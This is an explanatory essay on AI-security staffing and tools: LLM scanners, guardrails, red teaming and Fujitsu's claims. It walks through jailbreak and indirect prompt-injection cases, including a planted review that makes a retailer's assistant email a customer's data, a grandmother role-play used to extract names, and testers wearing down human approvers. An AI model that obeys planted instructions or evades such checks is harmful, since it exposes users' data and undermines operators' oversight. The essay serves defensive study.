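# The shortage of security experts and the growth of attacks on generative AI: can organisations deploy it safely?

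## The claim, its origin and the basic terms

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or computer code in response to a request. Most business systems discussed here use a large language model (LLM), a program that learns from a vast body of text how to continue a passage one small piece at a time. Few organisations train their own LLM. Most obtain one from a provider, a company that trains a model and offers it to others, and become deployers when they build it into a product or workflow and run it. The people doing this work may well be non-experts, meaning developers or administrators with no specialist training in AI security.

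Fujitsu, the Japanese technology company, offers a vulnerability scanner and guardrails for large language models. In *LLM Vulnerability Scanner and Guardrails*, an undated product page, the company argues that attacks on generative AI are growing in number, that new methods keep emerging, and that a shortage of experts makes countermeasures hard to put in place. It promises that its product "enables even non-experts to operate generative AI securely". Almost the same words appear in *LLM Vulnerability scanner and guardrails*, an entry in the online catalogue of AI tools run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The repetition adds no weight to the claim, because the OECD states that it neither vets nor endorses the tools it lists, and the entry has no use cases yet.

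The promise goes back at least to December 2024, when Fujitsu (2024) announced security technology for system administrators and operations staff without specialised expertise. It combines three statements, about the pace of attacks, the supply of experts and the power of tools, and each can be true while the others are false. New attacks could keep appearing even if there were plenty of experts. Experts could also be scarce when attackers had found nothing new for a year, because thousands of organisations had adopted generative AI at once. The statement about tools is the easiest to challenge, because a tool for non-experts relies on what experts know and can't supply a reliable defence if experts don't have one.

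The company's figures for its scanner show how easily pace and coverage can be confused. Fujitsu put the number of vulnerabilities covered at over 3,500 in the 2024 announcement, over 7,700 on the product page, and over 9,000 in *Why AI Security is the New C-Suite Mandate* (2026). In ordinary software a vulnerability is a particular flaw in a particular program, but here the word seems to mean a malicious prompt. In Fujitsu's *Next-generation security through AI agent collaboration* (2025), the researcher Omer Hofman describes the stock as more than 7,000 malicious prompts belonging to 25 types of attack, and the trade news site TechRepublic also divides the 7,700 into 25 types, or roughly 300 entries per type. The totals alone do not show whether a longer list reflects new methods or new wordings of old ones.

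The term "shortage" is similarly loose. Fujitsu's sister page, *Automating Security Operations with AI*, ties the lack of security professionals to a surge in cyberattacks and to more than 20,000 new vulnerabilities a year, a figure that covers software in general. People who can patch a server do not necessarily understand how an attacker manipulates a language model. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, reports in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that many professionals with web security experience misunderstand one of the main attacks on these systems. Criminals' use of AI to attack ordinary computers is a different problem, although Fujitsu (2026) makes much the same argument about scarce skills when it offers to look for exploitable flaws in customers' ordinary systems.

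### Two attacks on one assistant

Suppose a furniture retailer puts an assistant on its website. The retailer takes a model from a provider and gives it standing instructions, known as a system prompt, to help with orders, stay polite and never discuss one customer with another. It also connects the model to the order database, the refund system and an email account. These connections make the assistant an agent, meaning a model that can act through tools, for example by sending email or running code.

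A jailbreak is input from a user that gets a model to produce what its provider trained it, or its deployer told it, to refuse. For example, a visitor asks the assistant for instructions for making a weapon, and it refuses, as its provider trained it to. The visitor rewrites the request as a fictional scene, then in an odd style of writing, and eventually the model complies. If the same technique works for a wide range of forbidden requests to that model, it is a universal jailbreak. In its taxonomy of attacks on AI, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) distinguishes universality from transfer, which is the ability of an attack to work on models other than the one where it was discovered. NIST classes jailbreaks as direct attacks because the attacker is the person using the system.

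Another attacker, without using the chat window, posts a review of a lamp and hides in it an instruction to any AI system that may process the page. Some days later, a customer asks the assistant what buyers think of the lamp. The retailer's software fetches the reviews and adds them to the prompt, alongside the system prompt and the customer's question. The model follows the hidden instruction, looks up the customer's address and past orders, and emails them to a stranger. The customer did nothing unusual and may never learn what happened. This is an example of prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions planted in text it processes, such as a web page or email, against the wishes of its operator or user. NIST calls this form indirect prompt injection and notes that a third party carries out the attack, often with the system's own user as the victim.

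Simon Willison (2024), the software developer who named prompt injection, distinguishes it from jailbreaking by what is attacked. A jailbreak targets the safety filters built into the model, while prompt injection targets an application and only works if the developer has combined trusted instructions with untrusted text. The difference affects who can do something about the attack. The retailer had little influence over how well the provider trained the model to refuse requests about weapons, but its own developers chose to feed public reviews to a system that could also send email.

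Specialists use the terms "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" inconsistently. In Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking*, Sander Schulhoff recounts how a public discussion among specialists changed his mind about the two terms. NIST also uses the term "direct prompt injection" for cases where a user's own message overrides the system prompt. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that ranks software risks, defines prompt injection broadly enough to include a legitimate user's input. A figure for "prompt injection" may therefore include many jailbreaks.

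OWASP's ranking also shows how much of the concern rests on professional judgement. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners put prompt injection at the top of the August 2026 list for the third year running, while a ranking by recorded incidents alone would have left it out of the top ten. OWASP says this is because security teams fight it hard, so few clean cases reach a public database. That may be right, but the low count could also mean that attackers have so far exploited prompt injection less than defenders expected.

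### Why neither attack has an ordinary fix

Prompt injection takes its name from SQL injection, an older attack on websites. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. On a badly written site, an attacker can type a database command into a box meant for a surname, and the database runs it. Developers have a reliable fix, the parameterised query, which keeps the program's command separate from the typed text so that the database cannot treat that text as a command, however ingenious it is.

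A language model has no equivalent barrier between instructions and data. The retailer's instructions, the customer's question and the stranger's review all reach it as one stream of text, and at each step the model computes a likely next token (a word or fragment of a word). David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy like the one for SQL injection. Providers insert labels to mark which text comes from the operator, the user or an outside source, and they train models to give some sources priority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models infer who is speaking largely from how the text sounds, which limits how much the labels help.

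NIST and David C differ more in emphasis than in substance. NIST compares the mixing of data and instructions in LLMs to the flaw behind SQL injection. David C thinks the comparison is dangerous because it leads experienced developers to expect a fix that nobody has found.

Jailbreaks don't need text from a third party, so perfectly separating the sources of text would not end them. The model resists them through a trained tendency to refuse. Training makes refusal very likely for requests that resemble the training examples and less certain for requests phrased in unfamiliar ways. NIST describes two broad weaknesses that attackers exploit. Safety training may not cover everything the model is able to do, and training to follow a user's instructions may conflict with training to refuse. Once a jailbreak becomes known, a provider can train the model against it. This makes similar wordings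 less likely to succeed, but the provider can't rule out other jailbreaks by correcting a faulty line of code.

The behaviour is also statistical, in that the same input can produce a refusal on one occasion and compliance on the next. Testers therefore report an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve their goal. Suppose a jailbreak works on the retailer's assistant once in 200 attempts, a rate of 0.5 percent. A tester who tries it once has a 99.5 percent chance of seeing it fail and may record the assistant as safe. An attacker who tries it 1,000 times has a more than 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰), if the attempts are independent. Fujitsu gives the "non-deterministic nature of AI" as a reason for continuous monitoring and regular scanning.

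### Testing and filtering

The retailer could hire people to attack the assistant before criminals do. Attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses is called red teaming. A scanner is a program that automates part of this work by sending many test attacks to a model and reporting which succeeded. The part of the scanner that judges whether an attack succeeded is called the evaluator. This judgement can be close to mechanical for a conventional flaw, but a language model's answer usually requires interpretation, since a reply may begin with a refusal and then provide half of what the attacker wanted.

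A free scanner from the Chinese company Tencent contains both sorts of check. Help Net Security's *AI-Infra-Guard* (2026) describes one part that compares the versions of running software with a list of more than 1,600 known flaws, which requires no judgement about intent. Another part uses a language model to judge whether an agent's "skill", an add-on that extends what the agent can do, looks malicious. On a public set of 5,520 hand-labelled samples, this second check wrongly flagged between 1.20 and 18.67 percent of the harmless skills, depending on the model. Deployers choose the model, so two teams with the same scanner can get very different numbers of false alarms. The scanner also processes files that an attacker may have written, which exposes the scanner itself to prompt injection. Its makers have added protection, which they call a mitigation without a formal guarantee.

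Scanners find weaknesses but don't fix them. To block attacks while the assistant is running, the retailer could add a guardrail, a filter outside the model that checks inputs or outputs and blocks some of them. Fujitsu combines the two by using scan results to produce rules for the guardrail. Many guardrails are themselves language models, and NIST warns that they are open to attack and may fail on the same inputs as the model they monitor. Guardrails can also block harmless requests, which are called false positives. For example, a guardrail might block a customer's question about how to kill the bedbugs in a second-hand mattress because it contains the word "kill". A stricter setting will generally stop more attacks but also block more harmless requests, so a guardrail's success in blocking attacks means little unless its false positive rate is also known.

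Attackers can also use wording that a guardrail does not recognise. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack in response to the particular defence it faces. The visitor who changed the request until the assistant complied was doing this in a small way. Blocking every attack on a fixed list is easier than withstanding someone who can see an attempt fail and try again.

### Holding back and going ahead unprotected

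A shortage of experts could prevent organisations from deploying generative AI at all, or it could prevent them from deploying it safely. For example, the retailer's managers might hear about the planted review, find nobody who can advise them, and shelve the assistant. Or they might launch the assistant on schedule without protection, connected to refunds and email, with nobody checking what it does.

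David C advises that an LLM may be the wrong choice where a system cannot tolerate the risk that remains after every precaution. A retailer that holds back is therefore sometimes making the correct decision, not showing a lack of expertise. David C also fears that organisations will repeat the history of SQL injection as they build generative AI into most of their applications. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when databases were already a core part of many websites but few sites had protected themselves, and it took a decade of compromises and leaks to bring better defaults. In *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)*, Vendrell Farreny, Jordà Roca and colleagues (2026) also describe deployment outpacing security, with developers who rush to market or lack the expertise to protect their applications thoroughly. They work for NeuralTrust, a security vendor, so they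 have a commercial interest in this diagnosis, as Fujitsu does.

What a tool has to achieve depends on which barrier is the real one. For organisations that are holding back, a scanner with a reassuring report may be enough to get the assistant launched. If the reassurance is undeserved, the tool has removed a barrier to deployment but made matters less safe. For organisations that have already deployed an assistant, reassurance does not help, and the tool has to reduce the number of successful attacks or the damage they do.

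There are four competing views on how to make up for the missing expertise. Fujitsu and other toolmakers argue that automated scanners and guardrails can supply enough expert knowledge for non-experts to run these systems securely. Others want to train and hire more skilled people, arguing that someone still has to judge what the tools report and how the whole system fits together. David C and OWASP advise deployers to assume that an attacker will eventually deceive the model, and to limit what the model can access and do when that happens. A fourth group would make providers responsible for security, arguing that a provider can change the model itself and that one improvement reaches every deployer who uses it.

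## The case for tools that stand in for experts

Toolmakers argue that finding an attack takes more skill than repeating it. A specialist may be needed to discover that a model stops refusing a forbidden request when it is disguised in a particular way, but once the disguised request is written down, anyone can send it to another model and check the response. A small team can therefore do the skilled work once, store the results in a product, and send every customer an update when it learns something new. The furniture retailer would benefit from the team's experience without hiring the team.

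Vendrell Farreny and colleagues also argue from the history of websites, where companies put a firewall in front of applications that their own developers had not made secure. A large company may have a chatbot in one department and a coding assistant in another, each with a different model and different precautions. Routing all their traffic through one checkpoint lets the company apply the same policy to every application. The researchers concede that the checkpoint would be unnecessary if each application were secure in itself, but say this is rare in practice.

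Fujitsu applies the argument to staffing. When it launched a platform for running generative AI in-house, Fujitsu (2026) listed a lack of AI engineers and the need to counter new threats among the obstacles its customers face. Kojima (2025), a senior research director at the company, argues in the slides *生成AI時代の新たなリスクに対応する“AIトラストとセキュリティ”技術* that customers can improve their security with their existing staff, because the product explains each weakness in terms a non-expert can follow.

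Without a tool, an organisation that has no security specialist will often do no check at all. An article on TechRepublic promoting Fujitsu's scanner cites a 2025 World Economic Forum report in which only 37 percent of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment. Many of the others would be better off with a scanner that finds some of the weaknesses, provided they don't assume it finds them all.

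### How a scanner works

Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, examined four free scanners and found the same basic design in each. A scanner's core is its test suite, which pairs each evaluator, the part that judges answers, with an attacker, the part that supplies prompts meant to draw out bad ones. The scanner works through the pairs and compiles the evaluators' results into a report. The whole team, which includes Hofman and Kojima, works for Fujitsu's research arm, so the paper also shows how the people behind Fujitsu's product think.

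The simplest method of attack is to send every target the same stored list of prompts. This makes it easy to compare two models, or the same model before and after a change, but the prompts aren't tailored to the retailer's business. A second language model can instead write the prompts during the scan. Giskard, a scanner from a company of the same name, takes a description of the application and, in most cases, uses a list of requirements that a proper answer must meet. The attacking model then writes prompts designed to make the target violate those requirements. For the retailer, one requirement might be that the assistant never discusses a customer's order with anyone else. The attacking model would pose as a series of customers with plausible reasons for asking about someone else's order.

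Some attacks take several messages. In PyRIT, Microsoft's free scanner, the attacking model can try again after each reply, while another model checks whether the attack has succeeded or should continue. Fujitsu's scanner also bases its next prompt on the target's last answer, which Fujitsu called "adaptive prompting" in its 2024 announcement.

There is a similar choice for evaluators. A string-matching evaluator searches the reply for particular words or patterns, such as an insult the attack was meant to make the assistant print. It is fast and gives the same verdict every time, but it would also flag a reply that quotes the insult while refusing to use it. A model-based evaluator receives the reply, and sometimes the original attack and the list of requirements, with instructions to classify what happened. It can recognise a harmful answer in words nobody predicted and explain its verdict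 in writing, but it can also be wrong in ways that are hard to foresee. *LLM as a Judge*, a study by Burton, Shala and Das of the security company Trend Micro, found that such judges can overlook some threats and be manipulated by adversarial prompts themselves.

Brokman and colleagues ran about 5,000 prompts against four models and labelled more than 1,000 of the replies by hand. Scanners that relied mainly on stored prompts attacked more effectively, while those with model-based evaluators judged the replies more reliably, although every scanner made notable errors. On this evidence, toolmakers would benefit from combining stored prompts with model-based evaluators.

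Non-experts see a scanner's results in its final report. Garak, a free scanner associated with the chipmaker NVIDIA, lists every prompt, reply and verdict, which gives specialists plenty of detail but may overwhelm anyone else. Giskard groups the failures by type and explains them. Fujitsu's researchers say their own scanner has a dashboard showing the attack success rate and the severity of what it found.

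A good report can reveal a weakness that casual testing would miss. Kojima describes a scan of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models. They resisted prompt attacks well on average but had very weak defences against requests for malicious software and phishing emails. A developer who tried a dozen assorted attacks might easily have seen only the good overall performance.

### How a guardrail works

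Vainshtein (2025), who leads Fujitsu's generative AI trust team in Europe, compared scanners in a talk for OWASP and also argued for guardrails, because a scan does not fix the weaknesses it finds.

Vendrell Farreny and colleagues propose a guardrail that first checks who is sending the message, how many they have sent and whether the format is suspicious. If the message passes, the guardrail monitors the model's answer as it comes out. It can block the answer, cut it off midway, mask a phone number and let the rest through, steer the user to a safe reply, or just alert an administrator. It then logs what happened and carries that information forward to the user's next message.

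That memory matters because an attacker can spread a forbidden request over several messages, each harmless alone. Recognising the pattern usually takes another language model that is given the whole conversation and the application's purpose, and the paper identifies this as the main difficulty in building such a system. When the model is an agent, the guardrail also has to check each use of a tool and the text that the tool returns. The planted lamp review would arrive in that text, so a filter on the chat window alone would miss it.

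How the filter reaches its decision affects how well a non-expert can supervise it. In WirelessWire's *AIを安心して使える社会へ* (2026), Hasegawa, a researcher at the Japanese telecommunications company KDDI, distinguishes guardrails that follow written rules from those that learn from examples. Written rules make the reason for a block plain, but the filter misses any phrasing they don't match. A filter that learns from examples needs many of them, which are hard to gather, and its verdicts are hard to explain. Hasegawa objects to a world in which something is unacceptable merely because the guardrail's AI has decided so. The KDDI team therefore estimates six personality traits from the text of an answer and uses the scores both to detect inappropriate answers and to give a reason. An administrator at the retailer would need a reason of this kind to tell a blocked attack from a customer's awkward question.

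Guardrails appeal strongly to deployers because they don't require changes to the model. Kojima presents this as an advantage of Fujitsu's product, and for the retailer, which cannot retrain its provider's model, it is close to a necessity.

### From a scan result to a blocked request

Fujitsu's approach is distinctive because it connects the scanner and the guardrail. It divides the work among three AI agents. An attack agent and a test agent make up the scanner, and a defence agent runs the guardrail. Omer Hofman gives an example of what the scanner looks for. The attacker asks the model to play a grandmother who reads out British names at bedtime, and the model replies with a few common first names. The reply leaks nothing, but the scanner still treats it as a warning because the same trick might extract real names from a model that has access to them.

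Suppose the retailer's scan finds this weakness. The dashboard shows how often such attacks succeeded and how serious they are, and the administrator can read a written explanation that the assistant might be tricked into revealing its customer list. The software generates a rule from the finding and passes it to the guardrail. When a visitor later tries the grandmother story, the guardrail identifies the message as malicious and rejects it. The model itself has not changed, and would still comply if the message got past the guardrail.

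How well the rule works depends largely on how broad it is. In Hofman's example of a blocked request, a user asks for the main components of the explosive TNT and says the question is for research. If the rule covers only that wording, an adaptive attacker will rephrase the question, and if it covers every mention of explosives, it will block chemistry students' questions too. Kojima reports experiments with a defence that extracts a prompt's structure and intent and judges those, so Fujitsu is evidently aiming for something better than a list of banned phrases.

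Who approves the rules also matters. The announcements of December 2024 and January 2026 both describe software that generates rules and applies them automatically. Fujitsu's current page for the in-house platform describes the technology in one place as "suggesting applicable rules" and in another as generating and applying them. Automatic application spares the administrator a decision, but it also removes the chance for someone to notice, before a new rule takes effect, that it will block ordinary customers. If the software only suggests rules, the administrator has to judge whether each one is sensible, which is the sort of judgement the product was supposed to make unnecessary.

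### What Fujitsu's totals count

The totals that Fujitsu publishes for its scanner have grown unevenly since the first figure of 3,500 in December 2024. Fujitsu's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), filed in April 2025, gives more than 7,700, which is more than double the first figure. The total was still 7,700 in Fujitsu's press release of January 2026, but had passed 9,000 by the end of March. Fujitsu probably adds entries in large batches or updates its publicity only occasionally, since it seems unlikely that attackers invented thousands of methods in one winter and then none for nine months.

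The unit being counted also changes. Kojima's slides of 23 July 2025 refer to more than 7,700 kinds of vulnerability, but in the interview five days later Fujitsu's researchers spoke of 7,000 prompts in 25 types. According to Kojima and the January release, Fujitsu devised some of the entries itself, and its product page describes a mixture of proprietary and open-source techniques. An outsider can't easily tell how much of the total goes beyond what is available free.

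Comparison with other scanners doesn't settle the matter. The four that Brokman and colleagues tested had about 5,000 prompts between them, in roughly 35 partly overlapping attack types. The security company Praetorian advertises more than 210 attack probes in 47 categories. Fujitsu's scanner would look more than 30 times as thorough as Praetorian's if a buyer compared totals, but less thorough if the buyer compared categories. Neither comparison is of much use, because each company draws its own categories.

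The retailer would learn more from a documented case at a business with a similar assistant than from any total, but the OECD's catalogue entry for Fujitsu's product still lists none.

### Keeping the tests up to date

If new attacks keep appearing, somebody has to keep updating scanners to test for them, so toolmakers might face the same shortage of experts as their customers. The best evidence that they can avoid it comes from *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system that turns a research paper about a jailbreak into a working test.

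One language model reads the paper and writes a specification, a second turns the specification into code, and a third checks the code line by line and sends it back with corrections, up to a fixed number of rounds. The system then runs the new test under the conditions described in the paper and compares its success rate with the paper's. If the new test's rate is more than ten percentage points lower, another agent looks for the cause and does one more round of repairs.

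Fang and colleagues did this for 30 published attacks, eight of which had no usable code from the original researchers. Each took 28.2 minutes on average, with no manual programming. They say that engineers who add attacks to a test suite by hand do so weeks or months after publication. Nobody can have been working on the problem for all of that time, so the saving in labour is smaller than the comparison suggests, but the whole delay matters to a customer waiting for an update.

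The reproductions were also faithful, with success rates on average 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones. That average makes the system look slightly more accurate than it is, because attacks that came out too strong cancel those that came out too weak. Ignoring the direction of the error, the typical gap was 5.7 points, and individual attacks ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 above it. This is accurate enough for a scanner, because the retailer needs to know that an attack works on its assistant, and it matters little whether the rate is 80 or 86 percent.

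Fang and colleagues ran all 30 tests on ten models. Attacks on GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, succeeded in 29.5 percent of attempts on average, but the rate for individual attacks ranged from zero to 94 percent. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from the same company, the average was only 9 percent, yet one attack that hides the request in a puzzle succeeded 82 percent of the time. These results support the toolmakers, because a deployer who tried two or three well-known jailbreaks could have judged either model safe or unsafe, depending on which ones they chose. The results also suggest that the number of different methods matters more than the number of prompts. Fang and colleagues recommend testing with a small but diverse set of attacks.

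The system's main limit is that it needs a published paper, so it cannot reproduce methods that criminals keep to themselves. The team also selected only papers that reported results on one of two standard sets of harmful requests, and it covered only jailbreaks in text, which excludes the planted review on the retailer's website. Results may also depend on how much the original researchers release. In a comparison of five attacks, the system's versions succeeded 86.3 percent of the time when it could consult the researchers' code and 66.5 percent when it had only the paper, though the team had picked some of the five because their gains were unusually large.

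*Jailbreak Foundry* also automates only half of what Fujitsu promises. It produces tests but leaves writing defences from published papers to future work. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could use the same technique to turn a paper into a working attack within an hour. They add that a paper or its code might contain hidden instructions aimed at the system's own models. If so, a toolmaker that imported new research automatically would be open to prompt injection through its update process.

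### The tools on offer

Several free scanners are available, and they differ in what users need to know. When Brokman and colleagues examined them in late 2024, garak had more than 20 pairs of attackers and evaluators, most of them based on stored prompts and string matching. PyRIT let users rewrite the instructions to both the attacking and the judging model, which is valuable to someone who knows what good instructions look like. It also offered a way to check the judge's accuracy. Meta's CyberSecEval mainly tested whether a model wrote insecure code, and extending it required knowledge of both cybersecurity and AI.

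Garak can also test a system with its guardrails switched on. NVIDIA's *LLM Vulnerability Scanning*, a documentation page for the company's free NeMo Guardrails, describes how the developers used garak to attack an example assistant built on Meta's Llama 3.3 model. Without guardrails, the assistant was vulnerable to several kinds of attack. It did best when one set of rules controlled the course of the conversation and another moderated its content. Protection was complete against some groups of attacks, but against one group, which garak labels "tap", it never rose above 11 percent in any set-up. The developers say they did not test whether the guardrails also blocked legitimate requests, so the retailer could not tell from these figures how many customers it might lose by using them.

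Installing a scanner can create a risk. Some large banks and manufacturers use Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, but Help Net Security reports that the free version has no login. It also holds the access keys for every model it evaluates. Its makers tell users to keep it off the public internet and put a separate access control in front of it. A security engineer would do this routinely, but a developer who installed the scanner because the company has no security engineer may not, and anyone who can reach the scanner over the network could then use it.

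Commercial products and cloud services take over more of this work. Trend Micro (2025) added scanning of language models and the applications built on them to its security platform, with itemised reports and recommended actions. Amazon offers guardrails within Bedrock, its service for running models, and Google has a filter called Model Armor. For AI agents that search for software flaws, Google Cloud recommends putting fixed policy checks first and using guard models such as Model Armor as a further layer. Agentic Software Engineering, an online guide for developers, likewise advises using providers' guardrails without relying on them, and adding one's own checks before and after each call to a model. A retailer with no specialist would still have to decide what those checks should be.

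Fujitsu's newest security service keeps experts in the process. According to Mynavi News' *攻撃者視点で悪用可能な脆弱性を特定。富士通がOpenAIの技術を活用したAI診断を提供* (2026), the company began using OpenAI's technology in November to test customers' ordinary software, and it cites the difficulty of finding specialists as one reason for the service. AI does most of the testing, but Fujitsu's own specialists check the results and order further tests if needed. The customer receives a report with suggested repairs, and Fujitsu tests again after the customer has made them. Testing ordinary software is different from scanning a language model, and the example is not evidence of how well guardrails perform. It does illustrate a more modest version of the toolmakers' case, in which automation lets a few experts serve many customers and an expert still checks the findings before the customer acts on them.

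## The case for training and hiring skilled people

Supporters of training and hiring think organisations lack the ability to interpret test results. A scanner can send thousands of prompts overnight, but someone still has to decide which successful attacks matter to the business and what to change in response. In their view, a tool extends what people with good judgement can do, but does little for an organisation where nobody can make those decisions well.

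Sander Schulhoff, who ran a prompt injection competition that collected more than 600,000 attacks, argues in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit* that a company learns almost nothing from an automated red teaming report listing a thousand harmful replies. Such testing always finds something, because no current language model resists every attack. He recommends that companies instead hire someone who understands AI security deeply or retrain their security teams. This expert would examine where the model connects to ordinary software, because permissions and access to data determine how much harm a successful attack can do. Schulhoff doesn't expect the expert to make the model itself resist attacks, which researchers at the leading laboratories have failed to do.

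SANS Institute's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026) makes a similar argument about security staff in general. SANS wants employers to stop counting vacancies and develop the people they have. In its survey, 60 percent of organisations called missing skills a bigger problem than missing staff. SANS sells courses to security professionals, and Schulhoff sells a course and consultancy, so they have as much to gain from this diagnosis as Fujitsu has from its own. The security work itself is better evidence of whether they are right.

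### An expert's work on the retailer's assistant

The expert would first list everything the furniture retailer's assistant can read and do. The developers know that it uses the order database, but they may have forgotten that its login gives access to every customer's record. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) recommends including plugins, prompt templates and the written descriptions an agent uses to learn what each tool does, since an attacker can hide instructions in those descriptions. Software can compile most of this list, but it is less likely to reveal that the "delivery notes" field is full of customers' door codes, which the expert could learn from any of the retailer's drivers.

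The next step is to decide what must never happen. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) advise testers to start from the possible harm and work backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it. The retailer might decide that the assistant must never send one customer's address to another or refund an order that didn't exist, whereas a rude poem would be embarrassing but tolerable. To rank these outcomes, somebody has to know how much money the company could lose through refunds before anyone noticed, and who has the authority to accept that risk. A scanner such as Giskard can test an assistant against a list of requirements, but somebody has to make these decisions first to produce the list.

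The expert can then design tests. Stored prompts are enough to test for many jailbreaks, but the planted lamp review needs a test that covers the whole attack. The tester posts a harmless dummy review, asks about the lamp as a customer would, and checks whether any email went out. Microsoft warns that tests of the model alone will miss several of the failures it found in agents. An expert also knows which tests to leave out. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a small model may not understand a request disguised in an unusual encoding, in which case testing for that trick wastes money.

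Some results will be ambiguous. The assistant might refuse to give out a customer's address but confirm that the parcel went to Leeds, or it might give an angry visitor a £20 voucher. The voucher could be good service or a successful manipulation, depending on the retailer's policy. An evaluator can apply a rule about vouchers thousands of times, but somebody has to write the rule first.

When an attack succeeds, the expert traces it to something the retailer can fix. In *The coming AI security crisis*, an interview on Lenny's Podcast, Schulhoff imagines a website that answers maths questions by having a model write code and then running it. A conventional security reviewer may see nothing wrong. Someone who also understands AI asks what the worst possible code would be and where it would run, finds it would run on the same server as the website, and moves it to an isolated container. The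 model is still as easy to trick, but the attacker gains far less. Schulhoff also describes a real maths site where someone had used this weakness to extract the site's access key for OpenAI's models. He considers the container a complete solution, which is too generous, since SANS Institute's *SEC536*, a course on attacking AI systems, covers ways of escaping from containers. In the retailer's case, a tool might block the planted review's wording, while an expert would ask why an assistant summarising reviews could look up an address at all.

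The last task must be repeated whenever the provider updates the model, because the assistant's behaviour may change even if the retailer has changed nothing. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend repeated rounds of testing and repair, partly because a repair can introduce new risks. Rerunning old tests is the easiest of the six tasks to automate, but a more capable model may also be able to interpret disguised requests that the previous one could not, and someone has to notice that the old tests don't cover these.

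Much of the knowledge missing from the tools in this example is about furniture retailing, and an outside security expert lacks it too. The manager who knows the refund policy may well not be an expert in AI security. The expert contributes by asking that manager the right questions and turning the answers into tests and permissions. A toolmaker could imitate part of this with a good questionnaire.

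### What automation replaced at Microsoft

Microsoft's AI red team has published the most detailed account of dividing this work between people and tools. By October 2024 it had tested over 100 products in more than 80 operations. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who belong to the team, say that the number of products and the growing range of risks made fully manual testing impractical, so the team built a scanner called PyRIT. It took over varying prompts, running known attack strategies and scoring simple replies. It could also repeat a test often enough to estimate how likely a failure was, which is tedious to do by hand.

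People still chose the targets and designed attacks that crossed from one part of a system to another. In one operation, the testers got a system to reveal the names of its internal functions, used planted instructions to make it write a script that called them, and ran the script to extract private user data. They wrote the prompts by hand. Another operation exploited an outdated component in a video application, without any need to trick the model. The component had a well-known type of flaw, which a tester who knew only about language models could have missed.

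The team could only partly automate the judging of replies. A model could recognise hate speech or sexually explicit text well enough, but was less reliable in medicine and cybersecurity, so the team brought in specialists. It also worked with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for testing how chatbots respond to people in distress. The need for people from different cultures was less clear. Microsoft did the later stages of training its Phi-3.5 models only in English, yet their refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. The team did not know whether this would hold for languages with less training text.

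This is good evidence of how one experienced team worked, but Bullwinkel and colleagues do not count the failures that people found and PyRIT missed. More of the work can also be automated now than in 2024, because systems such as *Jailbreak Foundry* can write new tests, which was once a job for a specialist.

Microsoft's 2026 update, based on a further year of testing agents, reports that testers most consistently exploited the step at which a person approves an agent's next action. They wore people down with repeated requests, or split a harmful action into small steps that each looked harmless. Putting a person in charge of approvals at the retailer would therefore achieve little unless someone also designed the approval screen to show what was at stake.

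### Why the skills rarely come together

The expert in the retailer's example needs to know how language models behave, how to secure an ordinary application, and how people use language to get what they want. These skills usually belong to people with different careers.

Schulhoff said on the podcast that he had repeatedly seen conventional security staff review a system without asking what would happen if someone tricked the AI. They are used to flaws that stay fixed once repaired. He thinks the right hire is probably an AI researcher. But he also sells a course for people with little or no background in AI, so he evidently believes others can learn the essentials.

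AI researchers, in turn, may lack security expertise. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) draws on interviews with 22 people who had worked on red teaming language models. All had a background in computer science and 14 described themselves as experts in language models or language processing, but only seven said they focused on safety or security. Fifteen were doctoral students, so the sample reflects the research community better than corporate security teams.

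People can acquire a feel for language, by contrast, without technical training. *Summon a demon and bind it*, a study based on interviews with 28 people who attack language models for curiosity, fun or the public good, notes that this kind of hacking requires no particular knowledge of computing. Participants most often called it "prompt engineering", but most did not find it as planned and deliberate as engineering, and many took inspiration from other people's prompts. The retailer may already employ someone with this talent in its complaints department, where staff hear all kinds of stories from people who want a refund.

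Microsoft assembled a team whose members, its leader wrote in SC Media, spoke 17 languages between them and included security engineers and specialists in neuroscience, bioweapons and social psychology. A furniture retailer can't do that, but it could hire a consultant for a week to work with its best complaints handler, which would bring together most of the skills at a fraction of the cost.

Many companies may not need even that. Schulhoff argues that a chatbot with no access to tools or private data can do little damage beyond embarrassing its owner. The retailer's assistant is in the dangerous minority because it reads text from strangers, has access to customers' data and can send email. If Schulhoff is right, companies need far fewer experts than the number of deployments suggests, although someone competent has to confirm that a supposedly simple chatbot has no access to tools or private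 data.

### What security staff report

In May 2026, ISC2, a membership body that certifies security professionals, asked 856 security professionals who used AI in their jobs how it had changed their work. Of these, 62 percent did not think AI had reduced the need for foundational security skills, while 26 percent thought it had (ISC2, *Rethinking AI's Impact on Cybersecurity Roles*, 2026).

Changes in how respondents spent their working time may explain this. Over the previous year, 65 percent had spent more time deciding when to trust or act on AI recommendations, and 63 percent had spent more time checking AI output. The amount of hands-on work had changed little overall, with 35 percent doing less and 32 percent doing more. About 89 percent had seen AI recommendations lead to incorrect outcomes at their organisation, and almost a quarter said their employers often or very often expected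 them to act on AI output without fully understanding how the system had produced it.

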